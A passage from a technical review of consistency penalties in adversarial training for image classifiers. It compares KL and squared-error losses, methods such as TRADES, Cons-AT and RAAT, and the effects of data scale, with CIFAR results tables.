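| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10, TRADES | 59.18% → 62.08% | 30.81% → 31.40% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16, TRADES | 60.46% → 63.99% | 33.49% → 33.65% |

With TRADES, squared error improved clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.5 points and robust accuracy by less than one point. On the ResNet-18, the 0.30-point gain in robustness is no larger than the variation between runs. The gains on the larger networks are slightly overstated. The table lists 61.51% for the WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, but Pang and colleagues report an average of 61.11% for the same settings elsewhere in the paper. However, they trained the squared-error models for half as many passes as the baselines, which should have put squared error at a disadvantage.

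Part of the gain in clean accuracy came from a lower penalty weight. The squared-error results with generated images use β = 4. At β = 6, the WRN-28-10 had 86.64% clean and 60.78% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the KL baseline on both. Lowering β to 3 added two points of clean accuracy, with robust accuracy at 60.89%. The comparison does not include KL networks retrained at these lower weights, and their clean accuracy might have risen too. At the same β, squared error is also a weaker penalty than KL on the images whose outputs change most under attack.

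### A defence of invariance

In the SCORE paper, Pang and colleagues assume that the most likely class stays the same throughout the ball, even though its probability varies. Defenders of invariance can base much of their reply on this assumption. An attacker succeeds only by changing the predicted class, so if the assumption holds, a network with constant predictions loses no accuracy. It may report the wrong confidence at some points, but robust accuracy does not measure confidence. Pang and colleagues accept that the label should be constant and object only to holding all the class probabilities constant.

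How much this objection matters depends on C. At a radius of 8/255, most photographs look nearly the same after an attack, and a person who was 90% sure of the class would rarely drop to 70%. If the true probabilities also barely vary, C is close to zero and constant predictions are nearly correct. In the interval example that Zhang's group used to motivate TRADES, C is large because a small change to an input changes its true class. However, the label is not constant in that example, so the SCORE paper's assumption also fails.

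Flat predictions also have a practical advantage. Under the margin theorem, a smaller local Lipschitz constant gives a larger safe radius for the same margin. A network that followed every variation in the true probabilities could have better-calibrated confidence but lose some of this protection.

The experiments on photographs also do not test equivariance, because every network in them minimised an invariance objective, with squared error in place of KL. They are evidence about the choice of discrepancy, but the case for a changing target still rests on the theory and the one-dimensional examples. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that limited training data can cause a trade-off between accuracy and robustness even with the right objective.

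*Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) keeps invariance as the goal and instead attributes the trade-off to gradient conflict, in which the penalty and the classification loss push the weights in opposing directions. It treats the clean representation as a fixed target, so the penalty moves only the attacked one. This removes the pull on the clean output that grows without limit under KL. VAT already fixes its target in the same way, but for training with unlabelled data.

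### KL as squared error plus cross-entropy

The work of Cui's group on decoupled KL shows that the choice between KL and squared error is less stark than it looks. They prove that KL(p ‖ q) has exactly the same gradients as the sum of two simpler losses:

¼ · sum over j, k of p_j · p_k · (Δ_jk − Δ′_jk)² − sum over j of p_j · log q_j

The first part is a weighted squared error on logit differences. Training treats its weights p_j · p_k and the attacked differences Δ′_jk as constants, so this part changes only the clean logits. The second part is cross-entropy with the clean probabilities p as soft labels. Training treats p as constant here, so this part changes only the attacked logits. Together, the two parts have the same gradients as KL but not the same value.

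If every pair of classes had equal weight, the squared part would be proportional to logit pairing's squared difference, after removing any shift common to all the logits. KL instead weights each pair of classes j and k by p_j · p_k, so pairs of unlikely classes get almost no weight. Every pair also gets little weight when the network is very confident. For example, p_j · p_k falls from 0.09 at p = (0.9, 0.1) to about 0.001 at p = (0.999, 0.001).

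If the clean output is a fixed target, the squared part has no gradient and only the cross-entropy remains. This happens in distillation, where the teacher is not trained, and in VAT.

#### The improved and generalized forms

Cui and colleagues make two changes to get what they call improved KL. First, they let the squared part move the attacked logits as well. Second, they replace the weights p_j · p_k with weights computed from the average probabilities of all images in the correct class. If the network mistakes a cat for a dog, the probabilities for that image put the most weight on pairs that include "dog", while the class average for cats puts the most weight on pairs that include "cat".

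The first change removes the limit that KL places on the gradient of the attacked logits. In the experiments, both parts have a weight of 5, which replaces the ¼ in the squared part. If the class-average probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) and an attack produces (0.01, 0.99), the cross-entropy gives the attacked logit a gradient of 4.5 and the squared part adds 12.2. Larger logit differences would increase the squared part's contribution.

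*Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds a third change by raising the weights to a power γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.4, the weight of 0.09 becomes 0.38 and that of 0.001 becomes 0.06. Their ratio falls from about 90 to 6, so confident predictions have more influence than under ordinary KL.

The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, averaged over three runs for the two new losses. AWP is adversarial weight perturbation. DM-AT trains on images from a diffusion model, 20 million for CIFAR-10 and 50 million for CIFAR-100.

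| Data set | Comparison method | Comparison | Improved KL | Generalized KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AWP | 85.36%, 56.17% | 84.80%, 57.09% | 84.80%, 57.09% |
| CIFAR-100 | LAS-AT | 64.89%, 30.77% | 65.76%, 31.91% | 65.76%, 31.91% |
| CIFAR-10, generated images | DM-AT | 92.44%, 67.31% | 92.16%, 67.75% | 92.16%, 67.75% |
| CIFAR-100, generated images | DM-AT | 72.58%, 38.83% | 73.85%, 39.18% | 73.65%, 39.37% |

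The comparisons with DM-AT best isolate the effect of the loss, because the new runs used DM-AT's code and settings and replaced only the KL term. Robust accuracy rose by 0.44 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.35 to 0.54 points on CIFAR-100.

A test on CIFAR-100 without generated images, which added the changes one at a time, found a larger effect. The baseline, TRADES with weight perturbation, a gradually increasing ε and ordinary KL, had 62.87% clean accuracy and 30.29% under AutoAttack. Letting the squared part move both sets of logits changed these only to 62.69% and 30.42%. Then smoothing the weights with γ = 0.4 raised them to 64.15% and 31.70%, and adding class averages raised them to 65.76% and 31.91%. Smoothing gave most of the gain in robustness, while class averages helped clean accuracy more.

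The earlier paper credits all of the last gain to class averages and does not mention smoothing, yet it reports the same final figures as the 2025 paper. In its distillation results, student accuracy is 71.80% after the first change, while the 2025 paper gives 71.60% for that step and 71.80% after smoothing. The "improved" networks may therefore have used smoothed weights already. If so, most rows of the table show the same method under two names and cannot show whether the generalized form helps.

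### RegMix and D2R

Two other methods from 2025 start from squared error and bring KL back. In Liu and Ojha (2025), in *RegMix*, the starting point is FGSM-PGK, a fast form of adversarial training that penalises the squared difference between the outputs at the beginning and end of the attack. Liu and Ojha argue that squared error treats the two outputs too equally. They replace it with

a · KL( f(x_end) ‖ f(x_start) ) + b · KL( f(x_start) ‖ f(x_end) )

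where a is about twice b. A second version adds a KL penalty between the output at the end of the attack and the clean output.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the second version raised accuracy under 50-step PGD from 55.31% to 56.83%, but under AutoAttack only from 49.51% to 49.86%. Clean accuracy fell from 81.58% to 80.08%. The gain under AutoAttack was 0.56 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.11 on Tiny ImageNet. With a WRN-34-10 and an attack radius of 16/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 34.59%, slightly lower than the 34.81% with squared error.

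RegMix made a much bigger difference to stability on the WRN-34-10. At 8/255, the robust accuracy of FGSM-PGK under AutoAttack fell from 52.36% at its best checkpoint to 40.25% at its last, whereas the RegMix network ended at its best value of 53.04%. Liu and Ojha do not isolate the cause, but stability may be a better reason than peak accuracy to use RegMix.

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *D2R*, train a small guide network on clean images alongside a larger target network. They build on LBGAT, which penalises the squared difference between the guide's clean output g(x) and the target's attacked output f(x′). D2R adds two terms to it:

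a · KL( g(x) ‖ f(x′) ) + b · | KL( f(x) ‖ g(x) ) − KL( g(x) ‖ f(x) ) |

The second term is meant to bring the two networks' clean predictions together, but it measures only how much the two directions of KL divergence differ. If the guide network outputs (0.9, 0.1) and the target network outputs (0.1, 0.9), the divergence is about 1.76 in each direction, so the term is zero even though the networks predict opposite classes.

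This fits its small effect in the experiments. On CIFAR-10, raising b from 1 to 20 increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.87% to 54.04%. Raising a from 20 to 30 had added 0.35 points but lowered clean accuracy by 0.61 points. Using both networks to generate the attacks added another 0.61 points of robust accuracy, for a final 54.65%, compared with 52.23% for LBGAT. Clean accuracy was 85.68%, 2.5 points below LBGAT's. Liu and colleagues did not test whether giving the squared error more weight would have traded clean accuracy for robust accuracy in a similar way.

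Pang's group improved its results by replacing KL with squared error, whereas RegMix and D2R, which share two authors, improved theirs by replacing squared error with KL or adding KL to it. Most of the improvements under AutoAttack were around a point or less, and each change of distance came with new penalty weights or other settings, so the evidence does not support a general ranking of KL and squared error.

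### Discrepancies between neighbour-distance vectors

The LSP penalty compares P, the vector of relative distances from an image to its neighbours at the input, with Q, the corresponding vector at the output. Wei and colleagues tested four ways of measuring the discrepancy between P and Q on CIFAR-10, without adversarial training and with an attack radius of only 2/255. The table also includes their network without LSP for comparison.

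| Discrepancy between P and Q | Clean | CW | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No LSP penalty | 94.56% | 3.68% | 6.26% |
| KL | 94.38% | 40.88% | 5.35% |
| Cosine | 92.67% | 56.52% | 13.60% |
| L1 | 86.42% | 57.17% | 13.60% |
| L2 (squared error) | 93.65% | 58.14% | 15.87% |

Wei and colleagues write that all four distances improve robustness against different attacks. KL does so only under CW, and its accuracy under PGD is lower than with no penalty. As in the main LSP experiments, CW was a far weaker attack than PGD, so the CW results are weak evidence of robustness. The comparison does not include AutoAttack.

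In the comparison of distances, L2 gave 93.65% clean accuracy and 15.87% PGD accuracy, about 12 points below the 28.00% PGD accuracy in the main experiments. A different penalty weight does not seem to explain the gap, because Wei and colleagues tried six values of β from 0.1 to 10 and none gave this pair of accuracies. While the gap is unexplained, L2's 2.3-point lead over cosine and L1 is not evidence that it works better.

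Even if this ranking is reliable, it might not apply to class probabilities, which differ from the entries of P and Q. With eight neighbours, those entries average 0.125 and are often similar. Take P = (0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.12, 0.13, 0.13, 0.14, 0.15) and let every entry of Q be 0.125. The squared error is 0.0018, KL and cosine distance are each about 0.007, and L1 is 0.10. Over this range, KL and cosine distance are about four times the squared error, so switching between the three mostly changes the strength of the penalty. L1 is about 55 times the squared error, which could explain why it reduced clean accuracy by eight points. Wei and colleagues do not report choosing β separately for each discrepancy.

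When the entries differ greatly, KL penalises different errors in the two settings. Between class probabilities, KL(p ‖ q) becomes large when an attack removes nearly all the probability from the right class. Between distance vectors, KL(P ‖ Q) becomes large when an entry of Q approaches zero, which means that the classifier has placed a neighbour very close to the image. This is harmless if the neighbour belongs to the same class, and may even help classification. The gradients also differ. For class probabilities, the softmax cancels the division by q_j that makes KL so steep and keeps the gradient on the attacked logits between −1 and 1. Relative distances do not pass through a softmax, so the division by Q_j remains.

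## When consistency penalties help

Changing the discrepancy measure rarely changed AutoAttack accuracy by more than about one percentage point. Studies that train several methods in the same set-up make it easier to distinguish the penalty's effect from those of training data, network size and training length.

### Distances between classes

The existence theorem in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* covers a radius ε only if images of different classes are at least 2ε apart. The study searched four data sets for the closest pair of images with different labels, using the ℓ∞ norm. It left out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

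| Data set | Usual radius ε | Closest pair, both from the training set | Closest pair, test and training image | Training distance divided by 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

Every ratio is above 1, so these images do not fit the interval example that motivated TRADES, where the classes touch. Strictly, the theorem concerns all possible images of each class, not just the collected ones. But the test images are no closer to the wrong class than the training images, which suggests that very close pairs are rare.

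Training may still fail to find the classifier that the theorem guarantees. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* proves this with an artificial task in which each example consists of d numbers. The first d − 1 are +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns a class to each combination of them. The last number is tiny, and its sign gives the class. An ordinary classifier can classify every example correctly from the last number, but an attacker can erase that number with a tiny change.

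A robust classifier must learn the rule one combination at a time. With d = 23 there are about 4.2 million combinations, and 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of them. No learning method can therefore exceed 50.6% robust accuracy, averaged over all possible rules, even though the classes are well separated and a perfectly robust classifier exists.

Photographs are far more regular than this, but the same paper found a milder form of the problem in them. CIFAR-10 images vary very little in some directions, and a classifier can reach good accuracy on unperturbed images using those directions alone. A robust classifier cannot use them because the variation is too small. Robust accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also rose reliably with the number of training images.

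### Smoothness and generalisation across methods

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* also compared its Lipschitz estimates with each network's training and test accuracy. These are its CIFAR-10 results under ten-step PGD at ε = 0.031.

| Training | Clean | Robust, test images | Robust, training images | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 425.71 |
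| Gradient penalty | 80.74% | 21.32% | 25.26% | 28.53 |
| LLR | 91.44% | 22.05% | 26.55% | 94.68 |
| Plain adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% | 93.45% | 26.23 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96% | 43.66% | 88.26% | 28.01 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55% | 46.63% | 94.30% | 22.42 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% | 91.23% | 13.05 |

Adversarial training and TRADES are almost fully robust on the training images but lose about half of that robustness on new ones. The gradient penalty and LLR have small gaps between training and new images only because they are not robust on either. LLR's ranking in this study is uncertain, because LLR did much better in experiments by Qin's group and this study was not designed to get the best result from each method.

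Smoother networks were usually more robust, but not always. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with β = 1 was less smooth than the gradient penalty (a Lipschitz constant of 2,145 compared with 887) but had higher robust accuracy (79.90% compared with 62.14%). Too much smoothing also reduced robustness. On a small MNIST network, raising β from 3 to 6 cut the Lipschitz constant from 7.83 to 2.87 and robust accuracy from 96.66% to 93.68%.

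If generalisation is the main obstacle, ordinary remedies for overfitting should help. The study tested dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. With TRADES at β = 6 on CIFAR-10, dropout raised robust accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32% and narrowed the gap between training and test images from 43 points to 26. It did not help plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but on SVHN it added 3.7 points to plain adversarial training and 5.1 to TRADES. These gains were measured with ten-step PGD, a weak attack by current standards, so their size is less certain than their direction.

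### What the loss contributes

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) compared losses more strictly in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with early stopping and tested it with AutoAttack's two versions of PGD and a multi-targeted attack. In a second setting, they added 500,000 web images that an ordinary classifier had labelled.

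| Training | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, ε = 8/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| Plain, ε = 9.6/255 | 83.60% | 51.81% | 89.39% | 58.77% |
| TRADES | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |
| MART | 80.51% | 51.93% | 90.45% | 58.25% |

TRADES raised robust accuracy by about one point over plain adversarial training, with or without extra images, while the extra images added about 7.5 points with either loss. Ten runs of plain adversarial training varied by only about a quarter of a point, so the gain from TRADES is probably real, even though Rice's group had found that early stopping removed it. But TRADES also lowered clean accuracy by more than two points. Without extra images, plain adversarial training at a 20% larger radius came within 0.1 points of TRADES in robust accuracy and had higher clean accuracy.

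Other changes to training helped as much as the penalty. Averaging the network's weights during training added 1.4 points to the plain baseline without extra images and 0.7 with them. The choice of search for x′ also mattered. Without extra images, TRADES did better when the search attacked the correct label (52.76%) than when it maximised the KL divergence (51.91%). With extra images, it did better when the search maximised the KL divergence (59.45%) than when it attacked the correct label (58.98%).

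MART's advantage depended on the attack. Gowal and colleagues trained one large MART network with extra images. Its accuracy was 71.08% under 20-step PGD but 60.63% under their stronger attacks, a sign of gradient masking.

### Unlabelled images and clean accuracy

The label-free penalty is one way to use unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* compares it with robust self-training, in which an ordinary classifier first assigns a pseudo-label to each unlabelled image. All networks in the table below are WRN-28-10s, and the last four rows use the same 500,000 unlabelled images. The attack is 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255.

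| Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, labelled images only | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Label-free penalty on the unlabelled images | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Pseudo-labels, ordinary training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Pseudo-labels, adversarial training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Pseudo-labels, TRADES | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Compared with supervised TRADES, the label-free penalty raised robustness by 1.1 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points. TRADES with pseudo-labels raised robustness by 7.7 points and clean accuracy by 5.7 points. This difference is consistent with the split into natural and boundary error, because the penalty targets only boundary error, while pseudo-labels also teach the network which class to predict. On unlabelled images, the penalty is useful mainly when combined with pseudo-labels.

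The same paper offers an explanation of why robust training lowers clean accuracy when data are scarce, even if every altered image keeps its correct label. Its argument uses linear regression, where training a model with more weights than examples yields the smallest weights that fit the data.

Suppose the true output is x₁, and the only training example is (0, 0, 1) with output 0. The smallest weights that fit are (0, 0, 0). Adding the correct example (1, 1, 0) with output 1 changes them to (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the model now wrongly responds to x₂. If x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and x₂ has more than three times the mean square of x₁, adding this example increases the average squared error.

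This cannot happen with enough examples, because the examples then determine every weight. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training also reduced clean accuracy by less as the labelled training set grew. The paper also proves that, in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, a model trained by robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the ordinary model that supplied its pseudo-labels.

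### Millions of generated images

Extra images can be generated as well as collected from the web. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, generated up to 50 million images with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into pictures step by step. For the CIFAR-10 experiments, the diffusion model was trained only on CIFAR-10. They then trained classifiers on a mixture of real and generated images using TRADES with β = 5.

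In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) kept the same loss and β but scaled up further. Their best network is the WRN-94-16 on RobustBench. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, from a small TRADES network to the WRN-94-16. One pass means training on as many images as the original data set contains.

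| Network | Generated images | Passes | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | None | 400 | 54.37% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 63.35% |
| WRN-28-10 | 50 million | 400 | 64.53% |
| WRN-28-10, larger batches | 50 million | 1,600 | 67.17% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 70.69% |
| WRN-94-16 | 300 million | – | 73.71% |

Every row uses the same loss, so the loss explains none of the 19-point rise. The first million images account for nearly half of that rise. Going from 1 million to 50 million images added little unless the network was also larger or trained for longer. By comparison, TRADES gained only about one point over plain adversarial training in experiments by Gowal's group.

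Image quality also mattered. With a million poor images from a generator that took only five steps, accuracy was 57.78% instead of 63.35%.

More data also made the choice of β less important. With a million generated images, raising β from 2 to 5 increased AutoAttack accuracy from 62.32% to 63.35% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.46% to 91.12%. At β = 8, both were lower than at β = 5. In the original TRADES experiments, raising β from 2 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points, though on a smaller network. A developer with plenty of data can therefore choose a fairly low β and lose little robustness.

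#### Limits of scale

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict the loss from the size of the network and the number and quality of the training images. They found that earlier record networks had used computing power inefficiently. A network with a better balance between its size and the amount of training data matched the previous record with 20% less computation in training and 70% less when running.

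The laws also predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance this way would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. The prediction applies to this training recipe, and a better algorithm or architecture could change it. Since β stayed at 5 throughout, the laws don't show whether the penalty becomes more or less useful with scale.

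People also classify only about 90% of the attacked images correctly. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about a tenth of the images AutoAttack made against their best network no longer looked like their original class. This is compatible with the measured distances between classes, because an altered photograph of a horse can stop looking like a horse without coming near any real photograph of something else. But it violates the assumption that the correct label is the same throughout the ball. For such images, a penalty on changed predictions trains the network to give an answer that people would reject.

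### Robust overfitting and augmented copies

Extra data also removes most of the robust overfitting that Rice's group described, in which test robustness declines late in training. When Wang, Pang and colleagues ran TRADES without generated images, AutoAttack accuracy fell from 54.37% at the best checkpoint to 45.29% at the last. The drop shrank to 5.4 points with 100,000 generated images and 0.8 points with 200,000, and it disappeared with 500,000 or more. Longer training then helped, and with 20 million generated images, going from 400 to 2,400 passes raised final accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%. Without generated images, doubling the passes from 400 to 800 made the network slightly worse.

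Developers without a good image generator can try a consistency penalty between augmented copies. Cons-AT, which Tack and colleagues introduced in 2022 mainly against robust overfitting, makes two random augmentations of each image, such as different crops. It attacks both and penalises the difference between the two predictions:

β · D( f(x₁′), f(x₂′) )

Here x₁′ and x₂′ are the attacked copies. A network that has memorised how to resist attacks on one crop will often respond differently to the other, so the penalty discourages this memorising.

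In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) retrained Cons-AT and three older methods in the same set-up, with three runs each. RAAT is their own method. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 82.92%, 46.74% | 87.49%, 50.96% | 56.56%, 25.02% | 59.95%, 27.27% |
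| TRADES | 79.67%, 47.62% | 85.35%, 51.88% | 55.39%, 24.51% | 59.51%, 27.71% |
| MART | 77.93%, 46.70% | 82.78%, 50.89% | 49.83%, 25.00% | 56.84%, 27.97% |
| Cons-AT | 83.42%, 47.72% | 86.90%, 50.83% | 58.53%, 25.39% | 60.84%, 27.74% |
| RAAT | 83.69%, 47.94% | 87.54%, 51.76% | 58.53%, 25.65% | 59.89%, 27.81% |

TRADES again leads plain training by about 0.9 points on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it is ahead with one network and behind with the other. Cons-AT beats plain training under AutoAttack in three of the four columns, by 0.4 to 1 point, and has better clean accuracy in three of them. On Tiny ImageNet it gains 0.5 and 0.6 points. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they do not measure how much Cons-AT reduces the decline after that checkpoint.

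### Robust Alignment

Wang, Ye and colleagues developed RAAT to recover clean accuracy. They first studied "boundary" images, which the network classifies correctly but which an attacker can push into another class with a tenth of the usual perturbation. Training on these images with a tenth of the usual perturbation, or with none, hardly changed the network's robustness. Making the same reduction for the other correctly classified images lowered robustness considerably. RAAT therefore uses a small, fixed perturbation for boundary images, which improves clean accuracy.

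Its second part is a penalty on blended images. Like Cons-AT, it attacks two augmented copies x₁ and x₂. It then mixes the attacked copies in proportions λ and 1 − λ, and penalises the difference between

f( λx₁′ + (1 − λ)x₂′ ) and λf(x₁) + (1 − λ)f(x₂)

The paper uses the term "robust alignment" for its aim that the network's internal representation should change in proportion to the perturbation while the predicted class stays the same. Pang's group objected to constant predictions on similar grounds.

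In the paper's expansion of the penalty for small perturbations, the leading terms depend on the second derivatives of f. To this order, the penalty therefore depends on the curvature of the output and is unaffected by linear changes. This makes it similar to LLR and CURE, although it applies to the outputs instead of the loss.

In the table, RAAT improves on plain adversarial training by 0.5 to 1.2 points under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy ranges from 0.1 points lower to 2 points higher. Its lead over Cons-AT on the ResNet-18 is only about 0.2 points, no more than the variation between runs. When Wang, Ye and colleagues added RAAT to ReBAT, a stronger method from 2023, AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 50.72% to 51.65% and clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76%. The evidence that RAAT slightly improves both measures is fairly good, but it comes from one group and from networks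 trained without extra images.

### Consistency with a teacher

A network can also be trained to agree with another network. An ordinary classifier is an inexpensive teacher, because it needs no attacks during training. Al-Najjar, Megyeri and Jelasity, in *Adversarial Training without Hard Labels*, use the logits v(x) of such a teacher in place of the correct labels and minimise

w · [ ‖z(x) − v(x)‖² + ‖z(x′) − v(x)‖² ] + ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²

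up to a constant factor. The last term is logit pairing. Shrinking all the logits lowers that term, as it did in ALP, but it moves them away from the teacher's fixed logits and so raises the first two.

With ResNet-18 and w = 0.2, the method had 86.33% clean accuracy and 50.56% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.09% and 50.26% for TRADES. On CIFAR-100, it had 62.25% and 24.20%, compared with 57.23% and 23.83% for TRADES. Like TRAIN, it mainly improves clean accuracy. It showed no robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, where its AutoAttack accuracy was 50.63% at the last checkpoint.

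The most robust teachers can be the worst at passing on robustness. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, trained a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10 to match the outputs of different RobustBench networks on attacked images. The decline is how far the student's accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from its best checkpoint to its last. The final column gives the share of the student's adversarial examples that also work against the teacher.

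| Teacher | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack | Late decline | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTD, WRN-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 points | 98% |
| Rebuffi (2021), WRN-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 points | 68% |
| Gowal (2021), WRN-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 points | 15% |
| Bartoldson (2024), WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 points | 20% |

The worst teacher here is smaller than the WRN-70-16, which taught its student well. This is evidence against the usual explanation that a small student cannot imitate a much larger teacher. Lee and Chung found that the unhelpful teachers were extremely confident on images that fooled the student. The teachers' outputs on these images were almost the same as hard labels, and the student overfitted. Mixing the true labels into a good teacher's outputs also made its student less stable, which supports this explanation.

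One distillation method gives more weight to training images on which attacks made against the student also affect the teacher. Its students had higher accuracy under AutoAttack than those from earlier distillation methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The uncertainty in a teacher's answers can matter more to a developer than the teacher's robust accuracy.

### Evidence by condition

Nearly all of these comparisons used ten-step attacks in training, so the evidence on single-step training, where catastrophic overfitting is the main danger, comes mostly from the benchmark by Pan and Yao. Gowal and colleagues note that training with fewer than seven steps often leads to gradient masking unless the developer takes special care.

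| Condition | What the evidence shows | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Small data: the original training set only | TRADES adds about one point over plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, usually at a cost in clean accuracy, and less consistently on CIFAR-100. Cons-AT and RAAT add up to about a point and mostly keep clean accuracy. LSP's gains on subsets of CIFAR-10 have other possible explanations. | Good for TRADES on CIFAR-10, where two groups found nearly the same gain. Moderate for Cons-AT and RAAT. Weak for LSP. |
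| Large data: 500,000 extra images or more | Data, network size and training time account for most of the progress. TRADES still added one point with 500,000 extra images, and it is the loss behind the networks with more than 70% robust accuracy. | Strong for data and scale. Weak for the penalty's own share beyond 500,000 images. |
| Single-step training | GradAlign prevents catastrophic overfitting, but added noise gives nearly the same robustness in about a third of the time. ELLE, another linearity penalty, sometimes collapsed. | Moderate: one benchmark with three runs per method. |
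| No adversarial training | Gradient penalties, CURE and LSP leave networks far less robust than adversarial training does. LLR, which searches for x′ in several steps, matched TRADES in its own paper but reached only 22% in a later comparison. | Strong that penalties without a multi-step search fall short. Conflicting for LLR. |
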